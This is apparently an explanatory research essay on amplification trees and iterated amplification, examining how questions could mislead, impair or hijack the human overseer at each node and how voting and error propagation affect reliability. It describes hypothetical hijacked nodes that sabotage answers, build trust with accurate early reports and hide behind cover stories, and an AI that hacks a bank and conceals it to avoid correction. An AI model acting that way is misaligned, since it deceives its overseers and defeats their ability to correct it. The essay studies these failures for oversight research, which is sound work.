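# Questions That Break the Human Overseer in Amplification Trees

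## Amplification trees and the human at each node

An amplification tree is a proposed way of answering questions that are too hard for one person. Someone breaks the question into smaller ones and hands those to copies of themselves, who may split them again. The copies pass their answers back up, and the person at the top combines them. However, some questions may reliably mislead, distress or take over whoever reads them. Because every copy is the same person, every copy that reads such a question returns a corrupted answer, so asking more copies does not help.

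Although nobody can copy a person, a machine-learning model might learn to imitate one. Researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want) have hoped that a large tree of these imitators could find answers no human could, while still pursuing what the original person wants.

### The ideal tree

The idealized version of an amplification tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano (2018) described it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, an essay he first posted in January 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Each node in the tree is one copy of Hugh, together with the one question it receives and the one answer it returns.

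Multiplication makes a convenient small case. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from a research organization that studied how people might divide up reasoning, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Hugh, at the root of the tree, could split it like this:

- What is 300 × 5019? A copy answers 1,505,700.
- What is 50 × 5019? A copy answers 250,950.
- What is 1 × 5019? A copy answers 5,019.

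The copy with the first sub-question may also split it up. He asks another copy for 3 × 5019, gets back 15,057 and adds two zeros. Once the three answers are in, the Hugh at the root adds them up and replies 1,761,669. He has seen only one question, three sub-questions and three numbers, not the work behind those numbers. If the second copy had swapped two digits and returned 250,590, the Hugh at the root would have added correctly but given the wrong answer, 1,761,309.

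Hugh has to end the recursion himself. If he passes each question on unchanged, the chain of Hughs goes on forever and nobody does any work. Vaniver, a reader who commented on Christiano's essay, suggested the natural policy, which is for Hugh to answer the questions he can, split the ones he can't, and report back honestly when he doesn't know how to make progress.

Another reader, cousin_it, pointed out that the definition requires only that the process be consistent with itself, and more than one process may meet that requirement. One could be a tree in which every node returns the same "universal answer", a text that brainwashes the Hugh who reads it into returning that same text. Christiano agreed that when questions keep leading to further questions without end, the definition admits a class of solutions, and that ruling out a bad one takes work. A form of the worry is therefore present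 in the definition, even before any training.

Cousin_it asked how much such a tree could do with ten levels, if each person has one day and can put ten questions to the level below. Christiano guessed that it could do something in the ballpark of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if nodes can pass along pointers to material they have not read themselves. He added that most people are less optimistic. A tree of that shape has about 1.1 billion nodes, or roughly three million years of one person's time.

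Nobody has built a tree of people on anything like that scale. The ideal version is impossible because it needs unlimited copies of one human, each of whom would have to be paused while the copies below are working. With real workers, Ought prefers to use a relay instead. One worker handles a question up to the first sub-question, a second takes over from the written notes when the answer arrives, and so on. The second worker loses any thoughts the first did not write down.

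### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Iterated amplification is a proposal for approximating the tree with machine learning. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it using a human expert H and a model X. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of sub-questions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then writes a final answer. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what H does at each step, so that the human does not have to work through the millions of cases that training needs. H′ and X then answer many questions together, and X trains on the results until it can produce similar answers alone.

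At the start X answers at random, so H effectively works unaided, and X learns to copy the easy answers. H can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns too. Each round adds one layer of splitting to those X has already learned. If all goes well, the process ends with a model that approximates, in the paper's phrase, "an exponentially large team of copies of H". People often call the step in which H gets help "amplification" and the step in which X learns to do without it "distillation", so the whole process is also known as iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. The finished X answers directly, without the tree, and may use a method nothing like H's way of splitting the problem.

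Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and it worked. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a hand-written algorithm played the part of H. The experiments therefore give evidence about whether the training is stable but not, as they acknowledge, about whether people can split up real problems. They also can't show how a question might upset a human at a node, because no humans took that role.

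Another important condition in the paper is that the training questions must cover both the questions people care about and all the sub-questions that come up along the way. A designer can sample ordinary questions fairly easily, but it is much less clear which sub-questions a running tree will generate.

A model that imitates H well learns to write what H would write, including what he would write after reading something that disorients him. If an argument would persuade H to give up on the task and start working against it, a model that does the same when given that argument has predicted H correctly, so training does not penalize it.

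Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the proposal, granted in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly the human's alignment properties, and he counted this as a real advantage over a system that learns by seeking human approval. By the same reasoning, the imitation would also have the human's defects. Yudkowsky objected that exact imitation is a huge thing to ask for, and that a model which merely passes for human in conversation offers no guarantee about anything a human can't detect. Christiano, whose replies appear alongside, did not think perfect imitation plausible either and was not relying on it.

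Faults can come from imperfect learning or from the person being copied. Better training would reduce the faults from imperfect learning, but it would only copy the person's own faults more faithfully.

### What the tree is supposed to deliver

Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what someone would conclude given far more time and help than anyone has. The hope is that HCH's answers will go beyond what one person could work out and still serve that person's intentions.

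Multiplication doesn't show the second part, because a product is right or wrong whatever anyone wants. Christiano and colleagues give a better example, comparing two designs for a city's public transit. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what risks each one carries. Each question splits further, the first into questions such as likely ridership, waiting times and which passengers lose out. At the end somebody has to weigh convenience against money and decide which risks are acceptable, and H's intentions affect the answer through these value judgments.

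These questions are also where the scheme is vulnerable. The transit question has no outside measure of a good answer. The only standard is how H chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, which is the reason for having a human there. If H's judgment goes wrong at some node, there is no answer key to check it against.

The tree depends on its nodes staying competent and corrigible. A competent node gives a sound answer to its piece of the question, and a corrigible one is cooperative, honest and willing to help others notice and fix mistakes. The copy who looks into the risks of a transit design could fail on competence by trusting a bad cost estimate, or on corrigibility if something he read convinced him to steer the city towards one design and keep quiet about it. According to Ought, a mistake at the top makes the whole answer wrong, while a mistake lower down gets through if the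 people who use the result are not careful. A careful parent can sometimes catch a bad answer, but this is much less likely when the parent is the same person and would have found the same argument convincing.

Even if every node is good, the tree as a whole may not be. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a crowd of decent people who each operate one small part of a computer. None of them can see what the program does, and their decency does not carry over to it. Christiano accepted that well-behaved parts can add up to a badly behaved whole, but he argued that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures and that one can try to build the tree without introducing them. This dispute is about how the parts fit together, so it remains open even if no question ever breaks a node.

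Christiano noted that a more guarded human makes the system less capable, though more likely to reflect the human's interests. For example, if Hugh refuses every odd-looking question, he is hard to corrupt but not very useful.

Describing H as one man called Hugh is a simplification. In a real project, H would more likely be a process involving several researchers, software, written rules, and someone to call when a question looks wrong. This could make the worry less alarming, because a colleague who reads the same message the next morning may not fall for it, and a rule against acting on threats still applies when a researcher is frightened. But a team has shared blind spots, and a model that imitates the team will pick those up too.

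### Agent teams in 2026

Delegation among copies already happens with AI. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one Anthropic model, that reproduced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The team closely resembles an amplification tree in that many copies of one system work on pieces of a hard problem and their work is combined into one result.

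The differences are large, though. Those agents had a shared database. In the tree that Vaniver described, messages pass only between a node and the nodes directly above and below it, so copies on different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it. A shared database avoids that waste, but it also lets a bad idea reach every agent more directly. The agents run a general-purpose model, whereas the tree calls for an imitation of one chosen person. A proof checker can also reject a false step in a formal proof no matter how persuasive it looks, and the transit question has no such check. Developers don't always want more delegation, either. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) gives advice on when to use fewer subagents and fold their work back into one main loop.

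The weakness of identical copies carries over to AI agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI agents' outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. If so, a thousand agents would provide far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

### How the worry developed

Christiano raised the problem in October 2016, when he separated two tasks. Reliability amplification means combining copies so that the group fails by chance less often than one copy does, and security amplification means combining them so that an input that breaks the group is harder to find than one that breaks an individual. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that readers had been confusing two pictures of the human overseer. In one, the human reads whatever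 comes in, and a single corrupted copy could corrupt others. In the other, which Saunders took to be Christiano's real proposal, the human sees only inputs from a small, fixed set. Seeing how much this second picture demands made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach. In 2022 Udell treated "adversarial questions" as a separate problem, and judged them real but manageable for a tree that runs more slowly and declines some topics. More recent work has moved from exotic attacks towards ordinary human error. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) treats such error as a weak point of debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and models the human as someone who answers questions at the leaves of a recursive tree. If that human is systematically wrong about something, repeating the question doesn't help, and the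 protocol has to find different questions that avoid the error. Bowkis and colleagues extend the concern to AI agents doing alignment research, much of which consists of tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed work that had seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and found that the evaluators had probably been helped by knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

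## What it means for a question to break a person

Researchers mean different things by a question that "breaks" a person. Some mean that it turns the person against the task, and others mean only that the person gets the answer wrong. A tree's designers need to know which problem they face, because a lie is much harder to correct than an honest mistake.

### Competing definitions

In 2016, Christiano called an agent secure to the extent that it is hard to find an input on which it behaves badly. By behaving badly he meant something like failing to do even roughly what people want, which he admitted was slippery. The causes he listed ranged from trickery and threats to bugs in the software that shows the human the question. By 2018 he had a narrower definition, in which an attack is a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop being corrigible, meaning that it stops behaving cooperatively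 towards whoever is on the other end of the conversation. This includes a clever argument for sabotage that would work on every copy of a person who read it, but not an irresistible urge to watch the world burn that someone feels on one day in a million, which is just bad luck.

Udell's "adversarial questions" are narrower still. They lead a particular researcher to rethink his goals so thoroughly that he stops answering in good faith. Udell took the name from adversarial examples in machine learning, which are inputs that make a model fail because they differ from the data it learned from. He describes a model that looks for bone tumours in X-rays. If all its training images came from one hospital's machine, the model may have learned to rely on their tint, and it will then fail at a hospital whose X-rays have a different tint. Somebody could also change the colours on purpose to get a particular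 diagnosis, but the model can fail without anyone intending it. Similarly, people have only had time to think about a limited range of questions, and a large tree would go far beyond that range.

The idea of systematic error does not involve motives. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supposes that the human is wrong on a small share of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists likely reasons, including odd starting beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, all of which a person can have while honestly doing their best.

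An attack doesn't have to produce an error. For example, a copy of Hugh who has stopped cooperating and plans to sabotage the transit study might first send up an accurate cost estimate so that his parent will trust him later.

The agenda also assumes that there is a fact about how good an output is, and that people could in principle know it. This assumption fits cost estimates better than it fits the value judgments in the transit question.

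### Misled, impaired and hijacked

These definitions cover three grades of failure, and each does something different to the answer that goes up the tree.

A misled node gives an honest wrong answer. Suppose the copy of Hugh who studies a tunnel's risks reads a convincing but false survey of the ground and reports that the tunnel is safe. He still wants to help. If his parent asks how he reached his conclusion, he will point to the survey, and the parent can look for other evidence about the ground. The error is systematic if every copy would believe the survey, but it falls outside both Udell's definition and Christiano's later one.

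An impaired node keeps his goals but loses some of his judgment because what he read has upset him. The copy who looks into past tunnel fires might read survivors' accounts, skim everything else, and send back two lines that leave out ventilation, or he might send nothing. If the answer is missing, the parent at least knows that something went wrong, but a careless answer may look like any other short one. Christiano's broad 2016 definition covers this case, and UK AISI's would too if the omission made the answer wrong. Udell's doesn't, since the man hasn't turned against anybody.

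A hijacked node has abandoned the task or the goals behind it. Udell worries that such nodes would try to steer the result by selectively altering their answers. A report on the tunnel, for example, might be false only in the paragraph that decides the matter. The parent could have exposed the bad survey by asking for reasons, but a hijacked copy answers that question with a cover story.

A person can abandon the task and still keep his goals. A commenter on Udell's essay imagined that H knows that writing "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. H then receives the question "What is the capital of France?" He writes "42", and so does a tree of faithful copies. He has ignored the question, but his values haven't changed, and most people would be glad he did it. The commenter concluded that a tree with a person's values will dodge a question, or even manipulate the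 person who asked it, whenever the original human would do so in the same position. This is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the answers, because they can't tell from the outside whether a copy has a good reason to ignore the question or wrongly believes he has one.

The line between an honest mistake and a hijacking is also less clear than it looks. The test case in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a reply to Christiano, was an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank unnoticed, not knowing that its user would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it had hidden the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it.

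Saunders, who had proposed separating bad intentions from bad consequences, put the same case under intentions. He thought the AI had relied too heavily on a rough model of the user's morals instead of asking. His example of bad consequences without bad intentions was an AI that underestimates the police when its user doesn't mind the hacking as long as it doesn't land him in jail.

Christiano cares about this line because he hopes that an agent that makes mistakes but never works against correction will move towards good behaviour over time. He didn't think the bank hack was nearly bad enough to prevent that. But he said he had no simple definition of "corrigible". Wei Dai had taken the word to require a near-human ability to understand what the user wants, while Christiano meant only that the system helps as well as it can. For a tree, the most useful test of a doubtful case is probably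 whether the node would still tell its parent the truth about what it had done if asked.

### Three model cases

In 2016, Christiano described three weaknesses an agent might have and hoped that splitting questions into small pieces would make each one harder to exploit.

The simplest example is a magic phrase. Christiano supposes that an agent fails badly whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". In a harsher version, just thinking of the phrase is enough. If the letters appear one at a time, nothing happens until the agent reaches "not playing so", wonders how the phrase will end, thinks of "solitaire" and fails. It gets no warning, and it can't avoid a phrase that it doesn't know about. The words give the agent no reason to act differently, so its failure is plainly a defect. Christiano isn't claiming that people really have magic phrases. He also assumes that the phrase is unusual,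 and thinks that an agent that failed whenever it came across something as common as "one more" would probably be beyond help.

An unreasonably compelling argument is harder to classify, because it persuades Hugh through the same faculties as a good argument. Even if listening to other people reliably makes his beliefs more accurate, a much more intelligent speaker might find arguments that convince him whether or not their conclusions are true, and in the extreme case could talk him into almost any position. If the speaker could have persuaded Hugh to favour either of the two transit designs, we can infer from his preference for the tunnel only what the speaker wanted, not whether the tunnel is the better design.

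The last case is an appeal to a broken intuition. People sometimes answer a question within twenty seconds and can't explain the answer any further. Christiano supposes that most of these answers are right but a few are extremely unreliable. For example, someone considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture may panic and give an irrational answer. An adversary could build an argument whose conclusion depends entirely on that one reaction.

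One way to check an intuition is to change details that shouldn't matter and ask again. If the reaction disappears when the names and numbers change, the original wording probably caused it. Christiano would also look for reasons to distrust the intuition and treat the reaction as only one piece of evidence. If the intuition still prevails after these checks, he isn't sure on what grounds anyone could call it a vulnerability.

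### A defect or a good reason?

Changing your mind is often the right response to an argument, so it can't always count as a failure. To tell the difference, Christiano imagines someone telling Hugh that he will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly while knowing where it came from, and end up believing X. If Hugh trusts this prediction, he might as well believe X now. Christiano counts an evaluation as incorrect if Hugh, once he fully understood how the evaluation worked, would not think the argument should have convinced him.

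The magic phrase fails this test. Hugh would disown the change if he saw a record of himself turning to sabotage in response to the word "solitaire", but he would stand by his decision if the record showed that he had changed his preference because he found an error in a cost estimate.

A compelling but bad argument might pass Hugh's review in two ways. First, he may approve a summary of his reasoning, such as "I concluded that X followed from A and B", when the trick was hidden inside that step. A closer look at the step might then reveal it. Second, the summary may be accurate and Hugh may be wrong to find it convincing. This can lead to what Christiano calls a fixed point. Hugh is convinced by the argument, approves of how he evaluated it, approves of that review, and so on, however many times he repeats the process. If a bad argument of this kind exists, further review will not expose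 it. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He suspected that an argument that passed every review would be convincing for reasons the person endorses, and so might not be unreasonable.

This seems too generous, because the reviewer is the person whose judgment is in doubt. Converts, for example, usually approve of their own conversions. A copy of Hugh who hasn't heard the argument would be a better reviewer, but he can't fully understand the evaluation without learning the argument, and then it may convince him too. A summary of the argument would protect him only to the extent that it left out whatever persuaded the first Hugh.

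It's also unclear whether instinct or reflection should decide when the two conflict. Wei Dai described moral and philosophical reflection as a safety mechanism built into humans. A reader replied that instincts are the real safety check, because people may instinctively object to mass killing even when a grand theory justifies it for the sake of a better society. Wei Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience, and gave the example of a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved. Few people have instincts they could trust about whether it's all right to switch the game off if they save it first but never plan to resume it. Wei Dai later suggested using instinct and reflection as checks on each other. Christiano's test relies mostly on reflection, so it offers the least protection to someone whose theory is wrong and whose gut is right.

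An input can pass the test and still do harm. One of Udell's examples is a question containing a sound proof that Hugh, the researcher, will be tortured forever unless he replies in some arbitrary way. Hugh could check the proof, endorse every step and comply with good reason, but his answer would be worthless to the people waiting for it.

### Existence and frequency

Discussions of adversarial questions often confuse the claim that such inputs exist somewhere among all possible texts with the claim that one would ever come up in a tree.

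It is fairly easy to believe that strings that break a person exist. Udell points out that a single example would be enough, that evolution did not design human brains to be secure, and that people have explored only a tiny part of what can be put into words. Even with only lower-case letters and spaces, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 280 characters. If just one in 10³⁰⁰ of them could turn a reader against his task, there would be more than 10¹⁰⁰ harmful strings, but nobody reading strings at random would ever find one. This argument doesn't prove that such strings exist, and Udell has no example of a short one.

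This is why Christiano's idea of security depends on bad inputs being so hard to find that nobody will run into one in practice. He could only guess at how many questions would be safe. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions, drawn at random in the various ways he might think of to choose a question, would contain no attack on a thoughtful, well-briefed researcher. He felt quite unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰ questions and wasn't sure about anything in between.

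The frequency also depends on who or what chooses the texts. Udell contrasts picking library books at random with reading books recommended by someone who wants to convert you. He is somewhat reassured that people have written few texts that overturn a reader's goals, but he doesn't extend this reassurance to computer searches through texts that no human would think of. A commenter argued that adversarial examples can be almost impossible to eradicate and still matter little if no powerful adversary is looking for them. Udell agreed, provided the tree creates no adversaries of its own. Wei Dai suggested that a rival outside the tree could also search for an innocent-looking message that leads the tree to produce a harmful question internally.

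Honest errors can also become much more frequent inside a system than outside it. UK AISI distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people ordinarily receive, from the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters send them. Suppose Hugh is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions. If the debaters' tactics happen to produce only questions from that 1%, he will be wrong every time, even though the 1% figure was accurate.

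The people running the system can record which questions reach the humans, but it's much harder to tell how many of the answers are wrong. A commenter asked how anyone could check the error rate by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. The reply was that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes get closer to the truth, which gives some indication of the error rate. That should help with a cost estimate, but it won't reveal mistakes that the larger team would also make.

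## How rare failures become near-certain in a large tree

A failure that one person would hardly ever see can be almost unavoidable in a large tree, simply because the tree asks so many questions. Suppose Hugh fails on any question with probability p. He gets through one question with probability 1 − p and through N independent questions with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

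1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% at a million questions and over 99.99% at ten million. In the tree of 1.1 billion nodes that cousin_it asked about, roughly 1,100 nodes would fail. For a 99% chance of no failures in a tree that size, Hugh would have to fail on no more than about one question in 110 billion. One in a million is a convenient figure for the arithmetic, and people make ordinary mistakes far more often.

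*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for language models, which answer billions of queries a day. A million queries a day at this failure rate produce one harmful output a day on average. About 37% of days have none, but some of the other 63% have two or more, which brings the average up to one.

The formula assumes that p is constant and that failures are independent. In practice p may rise, for example if some process inside the tree searches for persuasive answers. N also has to count distinct questions, because a repeated question is not a new draw. Suppose a tree has a million nodes but only a thousand distinct questions, each of which goes to a thousand copies of Hugh. If one question in a million breaks everyone who reads it, the chance that this tree contains such a question is only about 0.1%,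 but a thousand copies fail together if it does, so the average number of failures is still one.

It's hard to show by testing that p is small enough. Christiano estimated that ten people could write about two million test questions in a year. Even if Hugh passed all of them, p could be as high as 1.5 in a million (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a tree with 1.1 million nodes would have between one and two failures on average.

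Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each question came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would make a model misbehave, fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries, and extrapolated to the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, this method needs near misses. If Hugh is perfectly safe on almost every question and certain to fail on a few, testers can't use the safe questions to predict the failures.

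### Two people with the same error rate

Let h(q) be the chance that a copy of the human fails on question q. The p in the formula is the average of h(q) over the questions in the tree. An average of 1% could come from a careless person who fails 1% of the time on every question, or from a person with blind spots who always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest. On a test of a thousand different questions, each would get about ten wrong.

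The difference appears when several copies answer the same question and vote. A majority of three careless copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Copies of the person with blind spots are still wrong on 1% of questions, no matter how many vote.

Angell and colleagues looked for this difference in five language models by repeating 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of requests produced at least one harmful reply. So on many requests the model's h(q) is small but not zero, which looks more like carelessness than blind spots. However, an automated judge scored the replies, and its occasional mistakes would also add up over 10,000 answers.

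Many questions will fall between these extremes, and then the result depends on whether h(q) is above or below one half. Suppose a question has two possible answers and 101 copies answer it independently. If h(q) is 0.2, about 20 copies will be wrong on average, and the chance that 51 or more are wrong is less than one in a billion. If h(q) is 0.6, about 61 will be wrong on average, and the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. A single copy would be wrong only 60% of the time, so the vote makes an error more likely.

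Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) show in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that a vote among enough samples from a language model settles on the model's most likely answer, whether right or wrong. Accuracy over a set of questions can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added, as they observed when GPT-3.5 answered physics questions. For example, suppose copies of Hugh are wrong 15% of the time on easier questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 60% of the time on the rest. One copy gets 67% of all the questions right, a vote of five gets 71%, and a vote of 101 gets 61%.

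The right answer can also win when most copies are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ enough from one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point about open-ended reasoning problems, which people and models can get wrong in many different ways. In a tree, this could help with impaired nodes, since distressed copies of Hugh may each leave out something different. It would help less with misled nodes, because copies who all trust the same false survey will report the same false conclusion.

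Statisticians describe the difference between carelessness and blind spots with a correlation, ρ, between the failures of two copies on the same question. If h varies from question to question with variance Var(h), then

ρ = Var(h) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation between votes, ρ, is 0 for the careless person and 1 for the person with blind spots. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, the vote share from N correlated votes fluctuates as much as the share from N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At ρ = 0.1, 101 copies are equivalent by this measure to about nine independent votes, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than ten.

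### A million easy steps and a few hard ones

Voting can work extremely well when no single step is very hard. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system completed it without an error. For each move, they gave the strategy and the current position to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, in separate calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

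If a single answer is right with probability r, and the winner needs a lead of k votes over one rival answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)^k).

A model that is wrong once in 1,000 moves has almost no chance of finishing this puzzle alone. Requiring a lead of three votes for each move raises the chance to about 99.9%. A lead of four would be enough for a billion moves, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. This works only if r is above one half at every move.

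The errors were not completely independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance, although Meyerson and colleagues reduced the number of these moves by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. One move took 18 rounds of voting before the correct answer won.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter puzzle on which voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of n pieces by sliding and jumping them. With 13 pieces in each block this takes only 195 moves, and Pushkin and Abbé again supplied the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini rarely erred on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces a side, but the rate with voting was only 16% with 12 pieces and zero with 13. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12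 disks, the same model's error rate was at most 8% on any move.

The length of a task is therefore a poor predictor of whether voting will prevent failure. One step with h(q) above one half can do more damage than a million steps with h(q) at one in a thousand. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a mixed group might get past them, but a tree made of copies of Hugh lacks that variety.

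### Reliability amplification

Christiano designed reliability amplification for decisions that may have many acceptable answers, where simply counting identical answers won't work. He assumes that each agent has a small chance ε of being bad and is otherwise good on every question. The scheme has four steps:

1. Pick three agents independently.
2. Let them discuss the question, and then have each one propose an answer.
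3. Have each agent vote for all the proposals it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If all three agents are good, the answer will be good. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, and the probability that two or more are bad is about 3ε². With one bad agent, picking a proposal at random would choose the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would be about ε, no better than a single agent's. The good agents therefore have to recognize good answers, or each other, better than chance. If the bad proposal is chosen only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3ε, and combining three such groups into a larger group can lower it further. In the best case, the two good agents always prevail and the rate falls to about 3ε², which is three in a million when ε is one in a thousand.

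A related scheme has worked on a small scale with language models. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had six copies of a model check each answer and sent it back unless at least four approved. This cut the rate of wrong answers to a maths problem, after a user insisted on a false solution, from 62% to 15.6%. In another test, it cut the share of a chatbot's replies that gave away a password from 22% to 3.2%. They proved that the failure rate can fall exponentially as more computation goes into checks, if the checkers approve some good answer more often than every bad one. An unreasonably compelling argument would break this condition, because the checkers would approve it more often than any honest answer.

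Splitting up questions raises the failure rate. If an answer depends on ten agents that each fail with probability ε, its chance of failure is about 10ε. Christiano hopes to alternate between splitting and voting so that the group becomes more capable and more reliable. But even with best-case voting, one round of splitting and voting changes the failure rate from ε to about 3(10ε)², or 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below about 0.33%. A starting rate of 0.1% falls to about 0.03%, while a starting rate of 1% rises to about 2.6%.

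The best case depends on several further assumptions:

- **Good agents can agree.** Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing at random. If the agents can't tell which answers are good, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%.
- **Their abilities are similar.** One malicious superintelligence could talk two ordinary people into almost anything. Since a group of three is about three times as likely as one agent to include a bad member, the scheme could then make failure more common.
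- **They can share a plan.** If a task takes many steps, the agent who proposed the first step may be the only one who knows how to continue. The others need to understand the plan well enough to take over if that agent fails.
- **They have time to spare.** Agents who are arguing over proposals have less time to think about the question.

The agents must also fail independently. Christiano agreed with a reader that three identical agents would be no use, and acknowledged that showing ten copies of himself the same clever argument for sabotage would produce ten saboteurs. His scheme deals with rare failures that could happen on any question, but not with questions on which h(q) is close to 1. Another reader asked what would cause a failure if no particular input did. The rare irresistible urge Christiano describes is one possible cause, but it isn't clear how much of the risk in a tree comes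 from failures of that kind.

### How independent are identical copies?

In the ideal tree, the copies' answers may not be independent. If two perfect copies of Hugh start in the same state and read the same words, they will write the same answer, barring any randomness in how people think. In that case h(q) is always 0 or 1 and voting is pointless. Voting can help only if the copies differ, perhaps in mood or in which day's Hugh each one reproduces. A model that imitates Hugh can provide some of this variation by sampling from the range of answers he might give.

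Samples from one model can vary a lot. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran several models at least 30 times on each question, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every run to a question about disconnecting it. They split the models' errors into a consistent part, which recurs on every run, and a part that varies between runs. The varying share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer, and shrank when several samples were combined. These results are encouraging for voting on long, hard questions, but they concern only the proportions of the two parts. Voting doesn't remove the consistent errors, which may be a small share of the total and still be too many for a large tree.

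Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

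A vote can therefore do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't always select the right answer. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Copies of one person share a lifetime of experience as well as a training set, so their errors probably overlap at least as much as those of rival companies' models.

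### When one bad node spoils the root

A failed node matters only if it changes the answer at the root. In multiplication, almost any wrong digit changes the final answer. In the transit study, a mistake in the tunnel's cost may make no difference if the tunnel would be far too expensive either way. Hugh might also notice an implausible figure and ask again.

A toy model, invented purely for illustration, shows how much depends on this. Suppose every node above the lowest level asks b sub-questions, each node fails by itself with probability p, and a parent who receives a corrupted answer passes the corruption up with probability s. There are b^d nodes at depth d, and a corruption that starts there has to get past d parents, which happens with probability s^d. The expected number of corruptions that reach the root's answer is therefore

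p × (1 + bs + (bs)² + … + (bs)^D),

where D is the number of levels below the root. With b = 10 and p at one in a million, the results are:

| Chance s that a parent passes corruption up | Six levels below the root | Nine levels below the root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1,111 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.000007 | 0.00001 |
| 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |

These are average counts, not probabilities. An average of 1.1 at s = 1 means about a 67% chance that at least one corruption gets through.

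The important threshold is bs = 1. If parents with ten sub-questions each catch more than nine in ten corrupted answers, a deeper tree is hardly more dangerous than a shallow one. If they catch only half, each extra level multiplies the expected number of corruptions by about five.

Measurements on AI agents suggest s can be high when nobody checks. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a single false claim through groups of language-model agents and fitted the chance that an agent would adopt it from one neighbour in one round of messages. This was 92% when the agents worked in a chain, 67% when they communicated through a central agent, and 37% when they all talked to one another. Even at 37%, the claim eventually reached about 98% of the group, because the agents exchanged messages repeatedly. A node in a tree normally answers once, so these figures are only a rough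 guide to s. The paper's model has a similar threshold, where errors start to grow once they spread faster than the agents recover.

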